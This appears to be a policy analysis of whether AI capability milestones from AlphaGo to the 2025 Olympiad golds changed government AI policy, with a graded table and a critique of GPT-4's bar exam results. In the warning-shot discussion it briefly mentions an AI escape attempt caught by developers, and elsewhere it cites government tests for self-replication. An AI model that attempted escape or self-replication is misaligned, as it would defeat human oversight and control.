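# Why AI Capability Milestones Did Not Trigger Large Policy Shifts

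## The claim, and what counts as a milestone or a large policy shift

Over the past decade, artificial intelligence (AI) systems have repeatedly achieved results that researchers had once treated as signs of major progress. Observers of AI policy often say that governments seldom changed course because of any one of these results. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is the person. Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950, and for decades it was the main measure of machine intelligence. Yet Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* observed that the pass "barely made the news".

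The claim is that individual capability milestones did not lead governments to make large policy shifts they would not have made otherwise. A capability milestone is a publicly reported result in which an AI system does something that people once treated as a sign of major progress. A large policy shift is a binding duty or limit on AI developers, or a comparable change in spending or institutions, that departs from the government's earlier course. A shift prompted by overall AI progress or by a scandal would not refute the claim.

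The hardest part to check is whether the government would have made the change anyway. After the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, no new nuclear plant began construction in the United States for decades. But AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of events that shaped policy on older technologies, records that before the accident, safety rules were tightening and the industry had cancelled many planned plants. The accident sped up a change that was already under way. For AI, the same check is whether a draft of the law existed before the result, and whether officials gave the result as their reason. One clear case of a government changing course because of a milestone would be an exception to the claim, but several such cases among the best-known milestones would refute it.

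### Benchmarks, saturation, frontier models and AGI

Many milestones are scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that developers use to compare AI systems. A benchmark is saturated when leading systems score so close to its maximum that it no longer separates them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, notes that leading benchmarks often become saturated within two years of release.

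*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines an index of benchmark saturation. It divides the gap between the highest and fifth-highest scores on a benchmark by the standard error of that gap, which is roughly the difference that chance alone would produce. If R is the result, the index is exp(−R²), which runs from 0 to 1 and approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error.

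Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, and the best model answers 92% of them correctly and the fifth-best 90%. The method is designed to discount large test sets, so by default it counts the 10,000 questions as 100, the square root. The standard error is then about four percentage points, R is about 0.5 and the index is about 0.78, which is in the band Akhtar and colleagues label high. Of the 60 language benchmarks they examined, 29 were in that band or the one above it.

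The index measures only how close the top models' scores are to one another, so it can be high even when every model does badly. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and use "saturation" only when the scores cluster near the maximum. A human-level score doesn't imply saturation either, since several models can pass the human average and still differ measurably from one another. Newspaper accounts often confuse AI beating people at a test with the test being saturated.

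A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses a wider term, frontier AI, which also includes specialised models and the systems that developers build on them. Its definition is also based on capability and sets no fixed threshold for model size or training computation. It treats the boundary as moving with the technology, so a model can leave the frontier without changing.

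Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a disputed term for AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. The physicist Mark Avrum Gubrud introduced it in 1997. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Sarma and colleagues list half a dozen rival definitions, including one that compares a model with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains. GPT-4 scores 27% under that definition, and GPT-5 scores 57%.

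The wording of a milestone can greatly change forecasts and policy recommendations. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median AI researcher gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of fully automating labour only by 2116. In policy exercises in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with their definition of AGI. Under terms that Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in October 2025, an independent panel of experts has to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. A government waiting for AGI before acting would need a similar panel to know when AGI had been reached.

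### Four kinds of event

Accounts of AI policy often conflate test results, product releases, demonstrations of dangerous capability, and incidents. A government may react to one while commentators attribute its reaction to another.

A test result shows what a model did under known conditions, such as GPT-4 scoring in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam. Nothing outside the laboratory has changed that day. The date of a milestone can also be unclear. Anyone asking what governments did "after AI passed the Turing test" has to choose which reported pass to count from. A year before GPT-4.5's pass, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reported one in a simpler version of the test, where the judge talks to one party at a time. Judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time and took real people for people 67% of the time.

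A product release gives the public access to a capability, sometimes months after it was first developed. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a minister who first encountered AI through it was reacting to its reach as much as to its ability. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. The gaps between these stages can be long. In American manufacturing, productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power, though software spreads far faster than electric motors did.

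A demonstration of dangerous capability is evidence that a model could help someone do serious harm or do it unaided. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. Nobody had been harmed, and the tests had not shown that the models would give such help. Such capabilities may also arrive well before AGI.

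An AI incident has already caused harm. The World Internet Conference defines one as an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to consequences such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or loss of property.

The claim is about policy responses to capability results. A law passed in response to an incident or a product's sudden popularity is not a counterexample, however capable the system involved. Demonstrations of dangerous capability are a borderline case. It is fair to count them as capability results, even though this makes the claim harder to defend, so if a government acts on such a demonstration, the case counts against the claim.

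### Warning shots and fire alarms

The terms "warning shot" and "fire alarm" mark a similar distinction. In the definitions that AI Impacts collected, a warning shot is a global catastrophe that raises concern about later, worse ones. A fire alarm is a signal, possibly without any harm, that creates "common knowledge that action is now due and socially acceptable", meaning that people know this and know that everybody else knows it too. The term "fire alarm" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who argued in 2017 that AGI would have no such alarm.

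Few people use "warning shot" so strictly. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* describes a broad usage that covers any worrying event caused by AI, including an escape attempt that the developers catch before it does damage. This report uses an intermediate sense, in which a warning shot is an alarming event, usually harmful but short of catastrophe, that could prompt action against a larger danger. Incidents are therefore the natural candidates for warning shots. Milestones are candidates for fire alarms, and a Turing test pass could hardly have counted as a warning shot.

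Even harmless results may sometimes move governments. AI Impacts describes the cloning of Dolly the sheep, made public in 1997, as harmless and largely unrelated to genetically modified crops. Yet it lists the cloning, along with mad cow disease, among the events behind a sharp rise in European opposition to such crops and a de facto moratorium in the European Union. AI Impacts cautions that it checked some of its examples less thoroughly than others, and it is hard to separate the effects of the two events. Still, if the cloning of a sheep could contribute to a moratorium, the claim about AI is not true by definition and has to be checked.

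### Grading a government's response

The scale below is this reference's own ranking of government policy responses. A company's safety policy counts only if a government got the company to commit to it.

| Grade | Response |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Statements and hearings |
| 2 | Spending, new bodies or voluntary commitments |
| 3 | Binding duties to test or disclose |
| 4 | Binding limits on development or release |

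Grades 3 and 4 are large policy shifts if they depart from the government's earlier course. Grade 2 requires judgement. A small advisory office is not a large shift, but a national programme that redirects a research budget may be, even if its purpose is to speed AI up. AI Impacts includes the term "Sputnik moment" for this reason. It means an event, often a rival's technical success, that makes a country decide it must act and change course. The scale runs from no constraint on developers to heavy constraint, so a high grade does not mean the policy is good.

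Most policy responses so far rank low on this scale. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to require some practices by law.

An invented example shows how the grading works. In March, a model outscores every human candidate in a country's medical licensing exam. In April, a parliamentary committee holds a hearing, which is grade 1. In June, the health ministry opens a thirty-person office to test medical AI, which is grade 2. The following January, a law takes effect requiring developers to publish safety tests before release. The law would be grade 3 if the exam result had led to it, but ministers had introduced the bill a year and a half before the exam, with the requirement already in it, and the result changed neither the text nor any votes. The milestone therefore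 gets a 2 for the small testing office, and the example is consistent with the claim. If the bill had been failing in committee until its supporters used the exam result to win the missing votes, the grade would be 3 and the example would contradict the claim.

### Where the claim can mislead

Grading milestones one at a time works best if governments react to single events, and they may not. A cabinet could decide not to act on four results, then act on the fifth because the pattern had become clear. The policy shift would be attributed only to the fifth result, or to none of them if the law took two years to draft. Every milestone could therefore score zero even if the government was paying attention throughout.

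Delay matters most for recent results. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day. The result made international news, with headlines such as Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky calling it the challenge people had most often named in advance as a warning sign, and adding that a week earlier forecasters had expected it in 2035. If any single result could act as an alarm, this one would be a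 strong candidate. By early December governments had had two weeks to respond, too short a time to grade anything above a 1 with confidence.

The claim also misleads if readers take a grade of 0 to mean failure, because doing nothing is the right response to an uninformative result. A minister learns almost nothing, for example, from a new top score that lies within the noise of a saturated benchmark. Bengio and colleagues describe the wider problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which officials who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and officials who wait for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Sarma and colleagues would have model capabilities trigger security measures, and observable changes in the labour market trigger workforce measures. On that view, governments might be right to leave employment law unchanged for years after a model passes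 a bar exam.

There are three common explanations for the pattern, and more than one may be right. One is that experts disputed what the results meant, and once a machine could do a task, they often decided it had never required real intelligence. Another is that governments seldom decided in advance what level of ability would trigger a specific measure, because such levels are hard to specify before anyone has seen the systems. The third is that the response to a result depended on other circumstances, such as who held office and whether something had recently gone wrong.

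## What governments did after AI milestones from 2016 to 2025

Four milestones between 2016 and 2025 give the claim a fair test: AlphaGo's victory at the board game Go, the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, GPT-4.5's Turing test pass, and AI systems' gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each grade below covers the twelve months after the milestone, or runs to the end of 2025 for the two most recent. A high grade counts against the claim only if the milestone seems to have changed what the government did.

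### AlphaGo, March 2016

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. In 2014, people still expected such a win to take another decade, according to Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI*.

South Korea responded to AlphaGo within two days. *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem* (McFaul, Chahal et al., 2023) reports that the government announced plans to invest 1 trillion won ($863 million) in AI by 2020, including a research centre run jointly with companies such as Samsung and Hyundai. President Park Geun-hye credited the "AlphaGo shock" with persuading the country of AI's importance "before it is too late".

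No other milestone in these years is so directly linked to a government decision. South Korea's pledge was also large, at about $170 million a year for about five years. The United States government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), but the American economy was about twelve times the size of South Korea's. Relative to the size of its economy, South Korea pledged nearly twice as much per year as the United States spent.

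The pledge gets a 2 on the response scale. Whether it was also a large policy shift depends on how much of the money was new. Officials could hardly have designed a five-year programme in two days, so they probably had parts of it ready. McFaul and colleagues describe South Korea's AI policy as following a "well-worn playbook" of state-led technology programmes, which they trace back to 1962. The match probably determined when the government funded this familiar kind of programme, and perhaps how much it spent. That influence makes South Korea the clearest exception to the claim, although the money was meant to speed up AI development and put no duties on developers.

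The evidence that AlphaGo prompted policy is weaker for China. Its cabinet, the State Council, issued the "New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan" (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017) on 20 July 2017, sixteen months after the match. The plan aimed for a core AI industry with an annual output of 1 trillion yuan, about $150 billion, by 2030. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) quotes two professors who had advised on the plan and called AlphaGo's win a "Sputnik moment" for officials. Quartz gives the same account, but both relied on a single New York Times article, so the only evidence of a link is the word of two unnamed advisers.

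Much of the planning also began before the match. In May 2016 the government published the *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. According to the opening lines of CSET's translation, the plan was meant to carry out a 2015 State Council policy. Ding concludes that the 2017 plan formalised a focus on AI that was already widely known, and notes that Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before it.

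China's list of science "megaprojects", which come with substantial funding, gives mixed evidence of AlphaGo's influence. The government announced fifteen of them in July 2016, four months after the match, and AI was not among them. It added AI as the sixteenth in February 2017. A government having a Sputnik moment would be unlikely to have left AI off the first list, but officials changed their minds within seven months, and the advisers' account would fit a slower reaction. China gets a 2 because AlphaGo may have enlarged or sped up its programme.

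The White House's National Science and Technology Council chartered a subcommittee on AI in May 2016 and published its report that October. The cover letter gave image recognition as its example of machines surpassing people. Officials had asked for public comments, and the general consensus of the 161 responses was that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable.

The same officials asked researchers how a government could tell that general AI was approaching. Some suggested watching for success at broad, loosely structured tasks, such as a robot doing all the routine cleaning in a house. Others suggested looking for a single method that could replace several specialised ones, or for progress on technical problems such as transfer learning, which is applying what a system learned on one task to another. A win at Go would not have met any of these tests. The council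 recommended that the subcommittee monitor milestones and report on them to senior officials, but it did not say what the government should do when one was reached. The American response scores a 1, or a low 2 if the subcommittee counts as a new body.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2022 and 2023

The claim that AI milestones did not trigger large policy shifts is hardest to defend for the period after ChatGPT and GPT-4. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4, the model with the high bar exam score, on 14 March 2023. Over the following year, the European Union agreed on binding rules for general-purpose AI models, the American president imposed reporting requirements on developers, China regulated chatbots, and Britain and the United States set up institutes to test models.

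The EU was already writing an AI law. The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, an official history of the law, dates the European Commission's proposal to April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses, from banned practices down to spam filters, and a model with almost unlimited uses did not fit easily into these categories. Member states had noticed this problem before ChatGPT was released. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reports that they discussed a draft definition of general-purpose AI on 17 May 2022.

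The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, adopted its version of the AI Act in December 2022, days after ChatGPT's launch. Its provisions on general-purpose AI predated ChatGPT. Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act* notes that they had not changed since a compromise text of late September. They also had little content, because the Council left it to the Commission to define the obligations later.

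The European Parliament went much further. On 11 May 2023 two of its committees agreed a text that put duties directly on developers of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) called this "perhaps the most significant change" from earlier drafts. The full Parliament adopted its position in June, and its official summary mentions ChatGPT. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes Parliament's text as the first draft to take full account of developments in general-purpose AI.

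The new duties nearly kept the law from passing. Days before the final talks, six sources told Reuters (2023) that foundation models had become the main obstacle to a deal. Negotiators reached an agreement in December 2023 after a session that lasted 36 hours, according to Gstrein and colleagues. Parliament approved the law by 523 votes to 46 on 13 March 2024, a day short of a year after GPT-4's release. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

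These rules get a 3. Without ChatGPT, the EU would probably still have passed an AI law that mentioned general-purpose AI, but it would have left the duties for later and might have made them weaker. ChatGPT therefore did change the law, though by less than the dates suggest.

Gstrein and colleagues attribute it to ChatGPT's popularity, which they say surprised legislators. The timing supports their explanation. OpenAI had finished training the family of models behind ChatGPT in early 2022 and was selling programmers access to similar models well before ChatGPT launched. Governments showed little interest until the public could use the technology in a free chat window. *General-purpose artificial intelligence*, Madiega's March 2023 briefing for members of the European Parliament, listed concerns about privacy, intellectual property, liability and disinformation. A product with millions of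 users would have raised much the same concerns even if its model had failed the bar exam.

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence (Federal Register, 2023). Companies developing the most powerful models had to tell the government about their training runs, their protection of the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and the results of their safety tests. Until officials wrote a better definition, this duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. By published estimates, no general-purpose model at the time, including GPT-4, had reached the 10^26 threshold. The order also gets a 3.

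The order required companies to hand over the results of any tests they had run for particular dangers, including making biological weapons easier to acquire, finding and exploiting software flaws, and self-replication. Other parts of it commissioned a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies and called for better screening of synthetic DNA orders. This focus suggests that specialists in AI risk influenced the order, because they had been warning about these dangers for years and no one would infer them from an exam score or a count of ChatGPT's users. Biden's personal experiences also played a part. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, said that the president had seen fake images of himself and heard cloned voices, and that a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain had added to his worries.

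In 2023 the British government changed how it talked about AI faster than it changed the law. At the end of March it published a white paper that ruled out new AI legislation for the time being. In April it announced a £100 million taskforce on foundation models. In May hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A week later Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a summit on AI safety.

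At the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Britain turned its taskforce into the first national AI safety institute, and the United States announced its own the same week. Several companies agreed to let governments test new models before release, but no law required them to. Britain's response gets a 2.

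China gets the highest grade of 2023, a 4, because it put a binding limit on release. Its internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April and final ones in July, and in practice companies needed official approval before they could open a chatbot to the public. The regulator was extending an existing policy. It had issued rules on AI-generated images, audio and text five days before ChatGPT's launch, and its main concern was controlling what the chatbots told people. Italy's data protection authority also reached grade 4 for about a month when it blocked ChatGPT at the end of March, but its reasons were a data leak, the lack of age checks and doubts about OpenAI's legal right to use personal data.

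The measures and the reasons governments gave for them suggest that mass use of AI was the main cause in the EU, China and Italy. Expert warnings seem to have mattered more in the UK and the US. The main legal texts show no sign that AI exam scores influenced them.

GPT-4's abilities, however, helped to produce the warnings. In March 2023 an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, asked laboratories to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". ChatGPT also would not have reached 100 million users if it had answered questions badly. Separating capability from popularity and expert opinion therefore makes the claim that milestones did not trigger large policy shifts look somewhat stronger than it is. The events of 2023 show that governments did not ignore AI progress, but they include no case in which a particular test result changed a government's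 course. Because the product, the model and the warnings all arrived within six months, nobody can measure how much each contributed to governments' responses.

### Reversals and partial successes, 2024 and 2025

If capability had been driving policy, regulation should have tightened as models improved. In the United States it did not.

California came close to a 4. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of where a model would be used. Seventeen days before the veto, OpenAI had released o1, its first model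 trained to reason at length before answering and a clear advance in mathematics and science.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office and less than fifteen months after President Biden signed it, according to the notes to *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Three days later he signed a new order, published in the Federal Register (2025), directing officials to review every action taken under Biden's. Models had improved greatly since Biden signed his order, but it was revoked because the presidency changed hands.

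The states then filled part of the gap. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employee whistleblowers. It doesn't ban unsafe releases, so it gets a 3. Capability evidence played a part. After the veto, Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice. Their final report, in June 2025, noted that evidence of AI's potential to help novices build weapons of mass destruction had grown even since their March draft. That evidence came from several companies' tests over many months, so it fits the claim's allowance for overall progress better than an explanation based on one milestone.

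New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill, also gets a 3. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

On 11 December 2025, between the two signings, Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told officials to look for ways to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws they considered onerous. At the end of 2025, two large states had enacted binding duties that had not yet taken effect. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The response scale has no grade for a government that tries to remove constraints on developers.

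### The Turing test and the Mathematical Olympiad, 2025

The preprint reporting that GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test is dated 31 March 2025. The result scores 0 because no government appears to have cited it as a reason to act in the rest of that year. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both became law later that year, but legislators had introduced both bills before the preprint appeared.

The fullest attempt to draw policy lessons from the result came from outside government, in a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way that appeared almost seven months after the preprint. *AI Passed the Turing Test. What Does That Mean?* (Sexton, 2025) argued that human-like AI had become a "category of regulatory concern". It mainly proposed a rating system for chatbots, modelled on video game age ratings, which an industry coalition could run. Even its case for action relied more on harm to users than on the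 test. Sexton described a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after becoming infatuated with a chatbot, and a 76-year-old stroke survivor who died on his way to meet a chatbot that had given him an address in New York.

European legislators also had less to do than the result might suggest, because the Commission's 2021 proposal already contained a duty to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. Before a test confirmed it, the legislators had assumed that chatbots would pass for people.

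In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Each scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Specialists had considered this a serious milestone. In 2022, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI gold by 2025 at about 8%, and Yudkowsky, who expected faster progress, put it at 16% or more.

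Two days after Google DeepMind's announcement, the White House published a national AI action plan with many measures to speed AI development. Trump had ordered the plan in January 2025 and given officials 180 days to write it, so it was already due that week and had nothing to do with the medals.

A better candidate is the Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to scientific research, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The medals may have made it easier to believe that AI could do original science. But in the order, Trump compared the effort to the Manhattan Project and justified it by competition with other countries and the promise of faster discovery, without mentioning the Olympiad. Without better evidence of a link, the Olympiad result also gets a 0.

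### What legislators talked about

Studies of parliamentary debate can detect reactions too weak to produce a law. For *When Politicians Talk AI*, Suter, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected transcripts of speeches from the US Congress, the European Parliament, the Parliament of Singapore and the Swiss Federal Assembly from 2014 to 2024. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) explains that they used software to group the speeches by topic, and that two people then independently sorted the topics into themes.

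Discussion of AI rose steeply in all four legislatures after ChatGPT's release, mostly because of concerns about ethics and regulation. Each legislature kept its own emphasis. American legislators talked about defence, Singaporeans about innovation and the workforce, and members of the European Parliament about ethical governance. Swiss legislators said little, mostly about regulation.

A study of the European Parliament alone, by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer, seems to conflict with this. It examined the narratives in the Parliament's documents from 2020 to 2024, meaning who appears as a hero or a beneficiary and what the story implies should happen next. CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from the German research centre where Goldmann works, reports that these narratives stayed largely the same throughout. Both before and after ChatGPT,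 the Parliament presented AI as something governments could control through coordinated rules.

Both findings can be true because one concerns how much legislators talked about AI and the other concerns the stories they told about it. Suppose a parliament's members mention AI in 50 speeches one year, 30 of which call for coordinated regulation, and in 500 speeches two years later, 300 of which do. Speeches about AI have increased tenfold, but the share calling for coordinated regulation is still 60%. The studies also used different material, with one analyzing speeches and the other parliamentary documents. And by 2020, when Goldmann and Plümer's period begins, the EU was already preparing its AI law, so the Parliament had a settled story before ChatGPT was released. Together the studies suggest that ChatGPT moved AI up the agenda without changing most legislators' minds about what to do.

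Even the rise in debate is hard to attribute to ChatGPT. European politicians would have talked more about AI in 2023 anyway, because they were negotiating the AI Act that year. The Act cannot be the whole explanation, since debate also rose in Singapore and Switzerland, which had no such law to negotiate. But ChatGPT reached all four countries at about the same time, so there is no unaffected parliament to compare them with. Annual totals also cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effects of GPT-4 and the expert warnings that soon followed.

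American state legislators were already considering AI bills before ChatGPT. In the Niskanen Center's podcast interview *Making AI policy* (2025), the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi described a study of 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, a period almost entirely before ChatGPT's release. States under full Democratic control were more likely to adopt AI laws, and states were less likely to adopt them when inflation or unemployment rose. Any estimate of the technology's effect on the number of AI bills after ChatGPT would therefore have to account for party control and the economy.

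### The grades

In the table, "link" means the strength of the evidence that the result itself, rather than earlier plans or other events, produced the response.

| Result | Government | Main response | Grade | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, March 2016 | South Korea | 1 trillion won pledge for AI | 2 | Strong |
| | China | AI megaproject, then the 2017 national plan (after 16 months) | 2 | Moderate |
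| | United States | Subcommittee and report | 1–2 | Weak |
| ChatGPT, November 2022, and GPT-4, March 2023 | European Union | Duties for general-purpose models in the AI Act | 3 | Strong for ChatGPT's popularity, weak for test scores |
| | United States | Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | 3 | Moderate, mostly through expert warnings |
| | Britain | Bletchley summit and AI Safety Institute | 2 | Moderate, mostly through expert warnings |
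| | China | Approval before public release of chatbots | 4 | Moderate for ChatGPT's popularity, weak for test scores |
| GPT-4.5 passes a Turing test, March 2025 | All | None attributed to the result by end of 2025 | 0 | None found |
| Olympiad gold-medal scores, July 2025 | All | None attributed to the result by end of 2025 | 0 | None found |

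## What exam passes and saturated benchmarks measured, and why standards were then raised

Exam scores had no visible effect on the AI laws of 2023. That would have been reasonable if, as many critics argued, the scores were poor evidence of what the models could do. GPT-4's bar exam result is a good test of this criticism, because the testers published the model's essays with the grades they gave them, and a critic later recalculated how the model compared with human candidates.

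### GPT-4 and the bar exam

Law graduates in most American states must pass a bar exam to practise. Many states share one, the Uniform Bar Exam, which takes twelve hours over two days and is worth 400 points. Half the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions. The rest come from six essays and two performance tests, in which candidates draft a document such as a legal memo from a file of materials. Pass marks range from 260 to 273.

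Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, gave GPT-4 an official practice paper for the multiple-choice half and the July 2022 questions for the written half. GPT-4 earned 157 points on the multiple-choice half by answering 75.7% of the questions correctly, compared with an average of 68% for students. The researchers submitted the written questions one part at a time, with light rewording, and two of them, a law professor and a licensed attorney, graded the answers at an average of 4.2 out of 6. These grades converted to 84 points for the essays and 56 for the performance tests, bringing the total to 297, compared with 213 for ChatGPT.

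OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave GPT-4's bar exam score as 298 and placed it in the top 10% of test takers, and the percentile was the figure that spread. OpenAI explained how it calculated percentiles for most of the other exams it used, but Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, could find no source for this one, and the exam's organisers do not publish percentiles. The best clue was a footnote in an early draft by Katz and colleagues, which mentioned a chart from "a recent exam administration". Martínez found a chart that fits this description, for the Illinois bar exam of February 2019, which puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

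February candidates are unusual because most law graduates take the exam in July, and many who fail try again in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam. On the Illinois chart for July, GPT-4's score falls to about the 68th percentile.

Martínez also estimated how GPT-4 compared with people taking the exam for the first time. Their average score is 287.6, and his figures imply a standard deviation of roughly 35 points. GPT-4 was therefore about 0.3 standard deviations above the average, or at the 62nd percentile. Some of those first-timers failed. About 31% of them score below 270, the most common pass mark, which leaves 69% who pass. GPT-4 beat 62% of all first-timers, so it beat 31 of those 69, or 45% of the people who went on to qualify. (Martínez's abstract says 48%, but his table of results says 45%.)

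| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4 still passed, by 28 points in most states. GPT-3.5 had scored around the 2nd percentile of first-time test takers, so GPT-4 gained about 60 percentile points in one generation. An official who read either "top 10%" or "slightly above average" would have been right to conclude that AI had improved very quickly at legal questions. The corrected figure mainly weakens the claim that GPT-4 was better than most lawyers.

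The written half of the exam is the least certain part of GPT-4's result. Official graders work from detailed guidelines, train together and do not know whose essay they are reading. Katz and colleagues knew they were marking GPT-4's answers, and they compared them with a state bar's sample good answers, whose scores were unpublished. Martínez calculated that if their marks were nine points too high, GPT-4's written score would fall from the 42nd percentile of first-time takers to the 24th. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that they could not reproduce official grading, but said that they had tried to mark conservatively and that peers who graded samples gave the same marks or higher. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, they rejected Martínez's conclusion.

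Casetext, which helped run the test, also had a commercial interest in the result. LawNext (2023) reported that it had recently launched a legal assistant powered by GPT-4. This doesn't show that the grades were wrong, but it was a good reason to have someone else mark the essays.

The multiple-choice score is much better supported. When Martínez repeated that part of the exam, GPT-4 got 75.6%, almost exactly the original result. He also found that the score depended on the instructions. GPT-4 got 70.9% right with a bare request to answer the question and 79.5% with detailed instructions and worked examples. Among first-time candidates, those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles.

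### Contamination and construct validity

Critics had two other objections to exam results, and both apply to most AI tests. One is contamination, meaning that test questions or their answers were in the model's training data. A contaminated score partly measures memory, so it overstates how well the model would do on new questions.

OpenAI checked for this by taking three random strings of 50 characters from each exam question and searching its training data for exact matches. Across all the exams, a minority of the questions appeared in the training data. OpenAI rescored each exam without them and reported the lower of the two scores. It found no matches for the bar exam. But a search for exact matches would miss a question that somebody had reworded or discussed online. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) points out that nobody outside OpenAI can verify the result, because the training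 data is secret.

The most direct way to detect contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores fall. Zhang and colleagues did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) for GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. Some models' accuracy dropped by up to eight percentage points on the new problems, but the most capable models' scores hardly changed. Contamination had therefore inflated some scores, but it explained little of the progress of the most capable models.

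The other objection concerns construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what people take it to measure. A contaminated test can still be designed to measure the right skill, but a test with poor construct validity would mislead even if the model had never seen its questions.

The bar exam has weaknesses of this kind. Martínez notes that it covers general legal principles rather than the law of any particular state, and that lawyers' work does not consist of answering multiple-choice questions. The essays are closer to that work, and GPT-4 did worst on them. People also take the exam from memory, whereas a model trained on a huge amount of legal text is in effect taking it with the books open. For a human candidate, passing is decent evidence of other abilities, such as dealing with clients, because the same people tend to have both, but nobody had shown that those abilities go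 together in a language model.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks of construct validity that come from psychology. Convergent validity means that tests of the same ability should give similar results, and discriminant validity means that tests of different abilities should give less similar results. If several maths benchmarks ranked models in completely different orders, they could not all be measuring mathematical reasoning.

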